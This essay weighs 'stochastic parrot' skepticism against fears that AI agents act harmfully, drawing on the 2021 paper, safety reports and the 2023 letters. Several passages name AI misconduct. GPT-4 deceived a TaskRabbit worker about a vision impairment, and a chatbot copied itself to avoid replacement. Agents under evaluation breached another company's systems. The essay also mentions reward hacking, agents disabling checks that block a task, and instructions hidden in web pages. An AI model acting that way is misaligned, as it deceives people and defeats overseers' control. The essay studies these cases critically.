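# AI as mere text prediction, AI as a danger that acts on its own: how two criticisms of AI interact

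## The two criticisms and the people who make them

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) make two complaints that seem to conflict. One, which can be called deflationary skepticism, is that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only predict text, understand nothing and owe their reputation to hype. Its best-known slogan is "stochastic parrot", a metaphor four researchers coined in 2021. The other, autonomy fear, is that AI systems will take consequential actions that people did not intend or cannot stop.

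Many critics hold some version of both criticisms, even though accepting the parrot metaphor seems to give them a reason to dismiss the fear that AI could run out of control. A program that merely strings words together does not sound capable of that. Knowing what the software does helps explain how they can hold both views.

### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, written P(next token | all tokens so far). Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Repeating this step produces a sentence, an essay or a computer program. The probability the model gives a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token based on the tokens before it.

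The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the data. This produces a base model, which behaves oddly. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Instead of answering, GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented president who had resigned "under fire", because in ordinary prose more prose usually follows such a fragment.

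In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Human raters may provide the scores or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check may score whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning therefore changes the training target from predicting text that people wrote to raising the expected score of text that the model writes.

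Piper concluded that it is wrong to call ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini simply next-token predictors. A reader commented on the article that language models are exactly that at every stage, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions. The reader is right about the mechanism, since a post-trained model still produces one token at a time. Piper is more accurate about behavior, because after reinforcement learning the probabilities no longer estimate what a web page would contain next. They favor whatever earned high scores, and the phrase "it only predicts text" doesn't describe what that was.

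An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts or other tools. Developers make one by adding "scaffolding", code that connects the model to a memory, a web browser or a whole computer. The user sets a goal in ordinary language. The model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the task ends. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (UN News, in Global Issues, 2026) distinguishes agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which only respond to questions or instructions.

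The prediction step doesn't have to change for this to work. A line of code that deletes a folder can do harm only when something runs it, and the loop does. Piper got GPT-2 this way, by asking Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, for a base model that Piper's laptop could handle, and had it running within five minutes. The skeptical reader had a worse experience with a Claude model, which added a major feature to a software project but also introduced subtle bugs that were slow to track down. The reader judged the result to be, at best, no better than doing the whole job by hand.

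### What the 2021 paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru is a computer scientist who later founded DAIR, a research institute on AI's social effects. They wrote more than a year before ChatGPT was released, about models that mostly completed text or sorted it into categories.

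Their claim about understanding rests on a distinction from linguistics. A language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings. They argue that training data contain only the forms, so a model has no access to meaning, and its good scores on comprehension tests partly reflect accidental cues in the wording. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they habitually imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions behind fluent text, even where there is none. They therefore describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, "without any reference to meaning". The educator Benjamin Riley, in *In defense of stochastic parrots*, used poker to explain the word "stochastic". Any single starting hand is random, but over many deals the hands settle into a definite distribution.

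Most of the paper, though, is about harm. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person, and noted that the people harmed by climate change are seldom those who benefit from the models. Datasets scraped from the internet overrepresent some people. GPT-2's training text, for example, came from pages linked on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of the site's American users were men. Models learn the prejudices in such data and repeat them. Extremists could use models to fill recruitment forums with posts from invented supporters. Attackers could extract personal information from a model's training data. Errors in machine translation can also go unnoticed when the output is fluent. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as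 "attack them".

In this argument, the model's lack of understanding is one reason for alarm, because people assume that someone is accountable for synthetic text when no one is. Bender and colleagues even called work on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development". But their list of harms does not include a model that works through a task with its own tools. Most of the harm they foresaw depends on a person reading the output, believing it or acting on it. They therefore neither predicted the problems with agents nor gave grounds for ruling them out.

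People have since come to use the slogan differently from the paper. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, read the passage sentence by sentence and reached a modest interpretation, "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability", though he admitted some confusion about what other people take the phrase to mean. Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published clarifications in 2026. Bender's criticism of hype has become more sweeping. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argued that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start, a label that the computer scientist John McCarthy and his co-applicants needed for a grant proposal in the 1950s.

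### Mild and strong forms of the autonomy fear

In its mild form, the fear is about ordinary error. An agent deletes files that its user wanted to keep, or spends money that nobody meant it to spend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Outsiders can also cause such failures on purpose by planting hidden instructions in a web page that the agent will read. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone has a chance to intervene. People can have this fear without thinking highly of the software, and a skeptic who thinks models are unreliable should expect more of these failures.

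The strong form is loss of control, which the same assessment defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the idea early in the history of computing. Experts still disagree widely about it. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The assessment concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems could not yet bring about such a scenario.

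A UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has since adopted a definition that is easier to meet. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The loss does not have to be irreversible. The panel wrote after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached another company's systems. It found that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people can reliably control agents today, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. Because there are now two official definitions, people who agree on the facts of an incident can still disagree about whether anyone lost control.

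### AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who work on these problems belong, roughly, to two communities. AI safety researchers mainly try to keep highly capable AI systems aligned with human intentions and under human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, made that risk a moral priority. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned the concern into engineering problems, such as harmful side effects, the supervision of systems too capable to check by hand, and "reward hacking", where a system earns its score without doing the intended task.

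AI ethics is concerned mainly with present harms of AI such as bias, surveillance, labor abuse and concentrated power. It draws on critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and its researchers examine the fairness, accountability and transparency of systems already in use. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to find a social arrangement that reproduces old inequities at scale and to ask whose interests the objective served. Ethics researchers therefore put more weight on regulation, institutions and a say for the people affected. The two communities share some technical problems, such as how to inspect opaque systems, but they have quarreled over priorities, very publicly around the open letters of 2023.

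### Why the critics do not fit into two camps

Critics do not always choose between the two criticisms, although it is easy to associate the text-prediction criticism with AI ethics and the autonomous-danger criticism with AI safety. The technology journalist Casey Newton drew a similar division in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* on 5 December 2024. One camp, which Newton associated with outsiders who post on social networks and write newsletters, holds that "AI is fake and sucks". The other, more common among people who build or study the systems, holds that "AI is real and dangerous". Newton placed himself in the second camp.

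As Newton reconstructed it, the "fake" position holds that language models predict text and do not grasp concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent. It adds that more data and computing power now bring diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore probably never earn back its investment. Newton countered with ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and examples of practical successes. He also noted that GPT-4 correctly answered prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had got wrong, which Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, had published. Marcus told Newton that newer models often train on the examples that critics publish and still fail on slight variations. That may explain GPT-4's success on the published prompts, but it is a weaker explanation for agents that complete unfamiliar jobs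 on someone's own computer, as Piper's did in 2026.

Riley, who counts himself an AI skeptic, answered within a week in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. He described eight groups, among them cognitive scientists, teachers, defenders of human art and "neo-Luddite" commentators, and put Marcus in a ninth category by himself. He asked whether the members of each group believe that AI is fake or that it sucks. His answer was no for seven groups and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. Riley reported that when he pressed Newton for examples other than Marcus, Newton could name only neo-Luddites. Teachers worry about chatbots because people are tempted to let software think for them. Bender and Gebru, whom Riley grouped together, regard AI and the companies behind it as powerful and dangerous. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), whom Riley also classified, wrote in *11th December 2024* that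 his label sounded right.

Riley's taxonomy is one participant's impression and doesn't show how many people hold each position, but it seriously weakens Newton's scheme. Part of the dispute is over the word "fake". Several of Riley's scientists accept the first step of Newton's argument, that scaling up language models will not by itself produce general intelligence, but reject the conclusion that there is nothing there. Bender comes closest to saying that AI does not exist, but means that a single label covers many separate products, some of them harmful. Newton conceded that both of his camps think AI could go very badly.

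Marcus is the hardest to place. He has called AI "wildly overhyped" and thinks it extremely unlikely that generative AI will lead to truly powerful machines, though he expects them to arrive by some other route. He also wants a dedicated regulator, arguing that nobody can guarantee that a given system will be honest or harmless. His doubts about the technology add to his worry, because he thinks people are handing responsibility to software that does not work as advertised. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he objected to the phrase "phony comforts" and complained that Newton had never engaged deeply with his arguments about the models' limits. In a later post, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he reported that Newton still thought the two-camp framing was fair.

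By September 2026 Marcus was also taking some warnings about extreme danger seriously. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall quoted Marcus's reaction to Coxon's alarming firsthand account of two leading AI laboratories. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon, but still found the account "disconcerting (and plausible)".

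Others have refused the choice in different ways. Dave Karpf argues in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real and the hype is manufactured. Quillette's *Terminators and Parrots* (2025) rejected both the parrot label, as "entirely inaccurate", and the expectation of human-level AI by 2030. Salvaggio defends the 2021 paper, but in *on flocks* stepped back from the parrot image for agents in particular, and now prefers the term "stochastic flocks".

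Mixed views like these could help or hinder public understanding of agentic risk, the risk of harm from what an AI agent does rather than from what a chatbot says. A warning may be more persuasive when it comes from someone like Marcus, who has spent years disputing the industry's claims and has no obvious wish to promote its products. But listeners may remember the parrot slogan and forget the warning. Piper complained in The Argument that the slogan, if true, would let people breezily dismiss anyone who worries that AI might act independently against human interests. Marshall saw something like this on 10 September 2026, when mostly left-leaning critics responded to the latest warnings with a reflexive "I don't buy it".

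## Can a system that understands nothing still be dangerous?

Several steps separate the parrot slogan from the breezy dismissal that Piper complained about. Someone who calls a chatbot a parrot may mean that it doesn't understand meaning, that it can't do much, that it will soon stop improving, that it poses no serious risk of acting harmfully, or that warnings about it are marketing. People tend to make these claims together, as though each implied the next, but the claims rest on quite different evidence, and a person can accept the one about meaning while rejecting the other four. The two criticisms contradict each other only if a lack of understanding would make harmful action impossible or unlikely.

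### "They don't understand meaning"

Bender is the best-known defender of this claim, and she argued for it before the slogan existed. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i, and understanding e means recovering i from it. A language model trains on expressions alone, so Bender and Koller concluded that it can't learn these pairs, however much text it processes.

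They illustrated this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, write to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day starts answering in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander reports an attack by a bear and asks how to fend it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to send. Four years later, Bender (2024) was still teaching the distinction between form and meaning in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*.

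Much here depends on the definition. In his close reading of the 2021 paper, Salvaggio himself raised the easy objection that the training data are full of people sharing thoughts with each other. He replied that the data preserve the wording but lose the intent: "A dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic." He also doesn't think tools change much. A model with live train data can give a traveler the correct answer about whether the train has left, but it receives the departure as more text. He found it harder to accept the paper's claim that a model's output reflects no picture of the reader's state of mind, since a whole industry tunes that output to an imagined reader.

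On this account, a model could answer every question about trains correctly without understanding a word. No display of ability can refute such a claim, so the claim is of very little help in predicting what a model can do.

In *No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), Margaret Mitchell narrowed the slogan further, saying that it describes language models but not AI systems. An agent, with its scaffolding, is a system in this sense. She also explained that people associate fluent language with intelligence, and that the phrase was meant to name the mistake of inferring that a fluent machine is intelligent. Exposing that mistake doesn't establish that the machine can't reason.

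Bender's clarification, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, appeared the same year. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to describe what people build and use a system to do, assign agency to those people, and avoid metaphors about thinking. A writer who follows this advice might replace "the agent decided to delete the folder" with "the software ran a command that deleted the folder". The second sentence is better, but the folder is deleted in both, so the rewording doesn't weaken the mild form of autonomy fear.

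### "They can't do much"

Bender and Koller drew one prediction from their argument about what language models could do. They wrote that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. But GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year, added two-digit numbers almost without error.

The weak step was the one from a lack of understanding to a lack of ability, and Bender's later survey of what people call AI helps to explain why. Her examples include software that calculates the likely shape of a protein and software that picks good chess moves. Both programs work, and we need not assume that either understands its subject. Bender stresses that such programs are purpose-built, and that calling them all AI creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. Her point is fair for protein and chess software, but it fits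 less well with a language model that writes computer programs, drafts letters and proves theorems.

Skeptics have also made the claim as a judgment about usefulness. Bender (2023) told an audience at a Toronto children's hospital that there were "almost no appropriate use cases" for language models, a judgment based on the models' bias and misleading fluency as well as their lack of understanding. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, called the machine "hopelessly stupid", citing his experience as an artist who looks for its glitches.

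By late 2026 the blunt version of the claim was untenable. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Computer checks reported in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*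 also confirmed it.

A model's proof that has been checked by Lean is awkward evidence for anyone who attributes models' successes to generous readers. Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that people supply the meaning of machine text themselves, but Lean accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Because those rules concern form alone, someone can accept the proof and still hold that the model's text has no meaning of its own. They can no longer infer from this lack of meaning that a model will fail at difficult work.

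A more modest claim, that the models are unreliable, is better supported. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

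Because the researchers began with known failures, the exam probably overstates how often models make mistakes on ordinary questions. Even so, a model that can give the right answer doesn't always give it, and this matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. If each step of a 20-step job succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the whole job succeeds about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Real agents do better than this only when they can test their work, tell that a step has gone wrong, and try again.

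### "They'll soon stop improving"

AI systems that are weak today may not be weak next year, so the claim that they will stay weak needs its own evidence. Marcus and the critics Newton described cited diminishing returns. Salvaggio added in October 2025 that many apparent improvements were "user experience design tricks" that made people trust the software more without making it reason better.

Four months later he had changed his emphasis. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) opens with the sentence "AI technology is advancing." He attributed real improvements to technical causes, such as producing many outputs and having other agents verify them, and told fellow critics that this was the wrong time to deny what users could see. He also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly preparing to go public, would escalate the hype, and he saw no conflict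 between that warning and the improvements he described.

The argument from diminishing returns also assumed that models improve mainly by training on more text. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code lets developers also train models on automatically scored attempts, which don't run out. This suggests a narrower prediction, that progress will be slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar prediction. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The Riemann proof is an extreme example of an easily verified task, since Lean can check every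 line.

Uneven progress of this kind isn't reassuring about agents. A coding agent can use a test to check whether its program runs, but no test will show that the user was fond of the old version, or that the folder it is about to clear holds the only copy of something. If agents' skill at carrying out commands improves faster than their judgment about which commands people would want, they will become more useful but also able to do more damage when they make mistakes.

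### "They won't do anything harmful"

Few critics deny that AI does harm, but some deny that it will do harm by pursuing aims of its own. Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* makes that case by checking two famous anecdotes against the transcripts.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots out, hired a human through the website TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Transcripts from the research group Apollo Research, which the essayist consulted,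 show that people had ordered the chatbot to pursue its goal "at all cost" and then given it an email explaining the shutdown and how the copying might work.

Hinton told the essayist that an agent that can form subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, so it will come to pursue survival without anyone asking. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called this a very old argument with a false assumption about how intelligence works. A person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nobody interferes. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further, arguing from what is known as the enactive approach that a system cares about surviving only if it has to keep itself in existence, as a cell does by making its own membrane and regulating what passes through. On his view,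 nothing happens to a language model if it produces the wrong words, and it lacks the core goal of self-preservation that caring about survival would require.

Di Paolo's objection seems to miss Hinton's argument. A chess program doesn't care about anything, but it protects its king because losing the king loses the game. Hinton's argument requires only a system that finds plans and a situation in which staying switched on is part of a good plan. Melanie Mitchell's objection is stronger because it is about behavior. Experiments can test whether agents reason their way to such plans and how hard people have to push them to do so. In the essay's cases, people pushed very hard.

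They also show the software complying. The essayist concludes that there is no reason to fear AI tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." That is a large exception for agents, because people routinely give them goals and access. Melanie Mitchell said that if people let these systems loose with access to a bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

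### An argument against autonomy that needs no mind

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the parrot paper, had already argued along these lines in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). She and her colleagues note that philosophers usually explain action by an agent's beliefs and desires, and that AI agents "are not known to have mental states" of this kind. They therefore doubt that the systems have agency. They sort systems into five levels by how much control over a program's behavior people have handed to the system, rather than by what the system wants.

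| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
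| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues then examined how moving down the table affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Language models give wrong and inconsistent answers at every level. In a simple processor an error puts a bad sentence on a screen, but in a multi-step agent it becomes the starting point for the next step. Actions that are each harmless can combine into something harmful, and an agent that operates a computer as a person would may delete files or spend money without triggering any alert. At the bottom of the table, developers no longer control which code can run, so they can't block what they didn't foresee. The benefits of autonomy also grow, especially the range of help an agent can give, but Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in the last level and recommend stopping before it.

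They cited a precedent from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. Those computers could do very little by today's standards, and nobody credited them with understanding. They were dangerous because of what they were connected to, so a system can be dangerous even if it understands nothing and has little ability.

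The argument has weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues inferred the link between autonomy and risk from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and did not measure it. Requiring a person to approve each step may also protect less than it seems to if the person stops reading what they approve. And it has become hard to tell which systems are fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but coding agents such as the one Piper used now routinely write and run code. Whether such a product counts as fully autonomous depends on how tightly its user or developer has restricted it, so those restrictions matter more than its level of autonomy.

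### The same average, a different danger

The danger from a given amount of autonomy also depends on how the errors are distributed. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 20 actions a day, and 0.1% of actions are errors, the agents will make 20 errors a day on average, out of 20,000 actions.

Suppose first that the errors are independent, so that each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing regardless of the others. The daily number of errors then has a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 4.5. Most days have between 11 and 29 errors, and a day with 40 or more happens about once in fifty years. If the company's staff can fix 50 errors a day, they will almost never fall behind.

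Now suppose that all 20,000 actions fail together on one day in a thousand and that nothing fails on the other 999. The average is still 20 a day, but the standard deviation is about 632. On the bad day, the staff fix 50 errors and have 19,950 left, which is over a year's work. Some of the damage may be beyond repair by the time they reach it. The chance of at least one such day within a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%.

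The company could easily be fooled. A month's trial of the agents that fail together would show no errors at all 97% of the time, while a trial of the agents with scattered errors would show about 600. A manager who went by the trial would choose the more dangerous system. Complete coordination isn't necessary either. If ρ is the correlation between any two actions' failures, the variance of the daily total is

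n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ],

where n is the number of actions and p the error rate. With n = 20,000, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 4.5 to about 63.

In some jobs, many errors together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Wrong payments and deleted records are like this, because recovery depends on having staff, backups and working systems to spare. The damage from misspelled captions grows roughly in proportion to their number. This is one reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy, as Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors proposed in a paper on agents that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) described.

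A thousand agents built on one model share its weights, so an unusual input that makes a bad command likely for one of them makes it likely for all. They might all read the same web page with hidden instructions, or receive the same faulty update. Training might also have given the model a tendency, such as disabling checks that block a task, that appears only under conditions the trial never produced. The word "stochastic" may mislead people here because it suggests dice or, in Riley's example, poker hands, where one player's bad luck has nothing to do with another's. To know whether failures will be scattered or simultaneous, the company needs a theory of what makes its agents behave as they do, but it doesn't need a view on whether they understand anything.

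Salvaggio tries to extend the parrot metaphor to agentic systems with his "stochastic flock." He argues that such a system stacks parrots so that their outputs interact, much as stock-trading algorithms react to one another at high speed, and that errors accumulate unseen until something breaks. He imagines a town that generates its own software for scheduling rubbish collection, then finds that requests go into a spreadsheet the software deletes every night. He also worries about household budgeting programs that work for the single man who made them but lead a single mother into overdraft fees.

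Most of his examples involve errors that build up along a chain. Having agents check each other, which he counts among the real technical advances, catches only some of these errors. If a second agent reviews every action in the imaginary company and independently misses one error in a thousand, the 20 daily errors fall to one every 50 days. But a reviewer that is a copy of the first agent, with the same blind spot, may catch none of them.

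### Powerful technology, slow institutions

One can take all this seriously without expecting AI to overturn society in a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists known for exposing exaggerated claims in their book *AI Snake Oil*, argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. They object to both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species. Some critics reject this compromise, including Watters (2026), who refuses the label in the title of her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, part of a series on critical perspectives on AI in education.

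In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position as a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's transformative potential and the other for how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects. They place many AI executives high on potential and low on bottlenecks, because these executives expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They place some of the industry's fiercest critics there too, and these critics conclude that society's main protection is to slow the technology down. Other people see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want more work from people who score high on both. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. People who score high on both would ask how to speed up drug testing, which the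 other groups pay little attention to.

This position rejects the claims that AI can't do much and will soon stop improving, but still gives reasons to doubt the more dramatic forecasts. It is less reassuring about agents. A hospital benefits slowly from a new system because it first needs approvals, training and money, but an employee can connect an agent to the company's accounts in an afternoon. The agent can do harm before institutions have adapted, and harm may be more likely during that time. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this problem by calling for a broad set of defenses, of which making models behave well is only one. They call society's resilience, its ability to absorb failures and recover, the most neglected of these defenses. For the company with 19,950 errors outstanding, resilience would mean backups, spending limits and a way to stop every agent at once.

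### "The warnings are marketing"

Fear sells, which could explain why so many people in the industry would call AI agents dangerous even if they weren't. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asked whether the story of a godlike superintelligence that will save or destroy humanity was "a massive marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power". The Quanta Magazine essay gave some evidence for this idea by pointing out that OpenAI's own published account of the TaskRabbit test left out the instructions and help that the researchers had provided. The omission made GPT-4 look more cunning than it was, and Harari gave the story free publicity by repeating it.

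This is a good reason to read companies' anecdotes with suspicion. But even if there is no danger, the people who warn of it may be sincerely wrong. Salvaggio left a conference on advanced AI thinking that the evidence was flimsy but the participants were well-meaning, and wrote that the field "is not full of cynics and frauds". He objected to their language because he thought talk of machines that scheme and plan encourages people to trust brittle software with jobs it can't do.

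Inferring in the other direction, from marketing to the absence of danger, doesn't work either. A warning should change someone's mind according to the rule

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger).

If companies would issue the same warnings whether or not their products were dangerous, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. So a person who fully accepts the marketing explanation should ignore the companies' warnings and form a view from other evidence. The odds would fall only if companies were more likely to warn about harmless products than about dangerous ones. A cynic could argue this by citing the tobacco industry, which played down real dangers for decades, but that is a different and bolder theory than the marketing explanation. The marketing explanation also doesn't account for warnings from people like Marcus, who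 have no AI to sell and a record of mocking those who do.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, has a subtler complaint, which applies to critics with no commercial motive. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype. The critic accepts the promoters' claim that a new technology is astonishing but replaces the benefits with harms. The public then hears that claim again, from someone who seems independent. Sinha (2026) made a similar charge in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, written in September after President Trump had told the United Nations that he preferred the term "super intelligence". Sinha argued that panic about rogue synthetic minds and utopian excitement depend on the same broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern and derail policy.

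Vinsel's charge of criti-hype applies when a warning takes its premises from company forecasts. It doesn't apply to Mitchell and colleagues, whose argument starts from the unreliability of language models and doesn't depend on the models being highly capable. The charge also can't settle whether a forecast is true. In 2021, a critic who worried about software that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would have been a clear example of criti-hype, whether or not the forecast was right.

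Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024 to criticize how academics choose their topics. As the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his complaint, progressive researchers publicly deplore the harms of technology but then study whatever is newly fashionable, even when hardly anyone uses it yet and it can't be what is hurting people. In 2024, starting with existing harms would have led a researcher to study older systems rather than AI agents. By the end of 2026, agents had introduced bugs into their users' software and broken into another company's network, so the same approach would have given a researcher reason to study them too.

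## The split between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

Researchers had argued for years about which of AI's harms to study first, and in 2023 a series of open letters brought the argument to the public. The letters and replies record the objections of prominent people on each side. Publication records cover thousands of less prominent researchers, but show only their co-authors and topics.

### The letters of 2023

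The exchange began on 22 March with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also asked for new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the pause would have exempted products already on the market and some AI research. The institute had to start verifying signatures after someone falsely signed as Xi Jinping. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

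The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away every job, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". They cited the stochastic parrots paper and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to support their claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The stochastic parrots paper supported only part of this claim, because it had warned of serious risks but had not credited the software with any intelligence.

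Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied on 31 March. In the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed some in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas and turned the discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds". According to the summary that accompanies the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they held that AI is already doing harm and that the people and companies that put it to use are to blame, so regulators should instead concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

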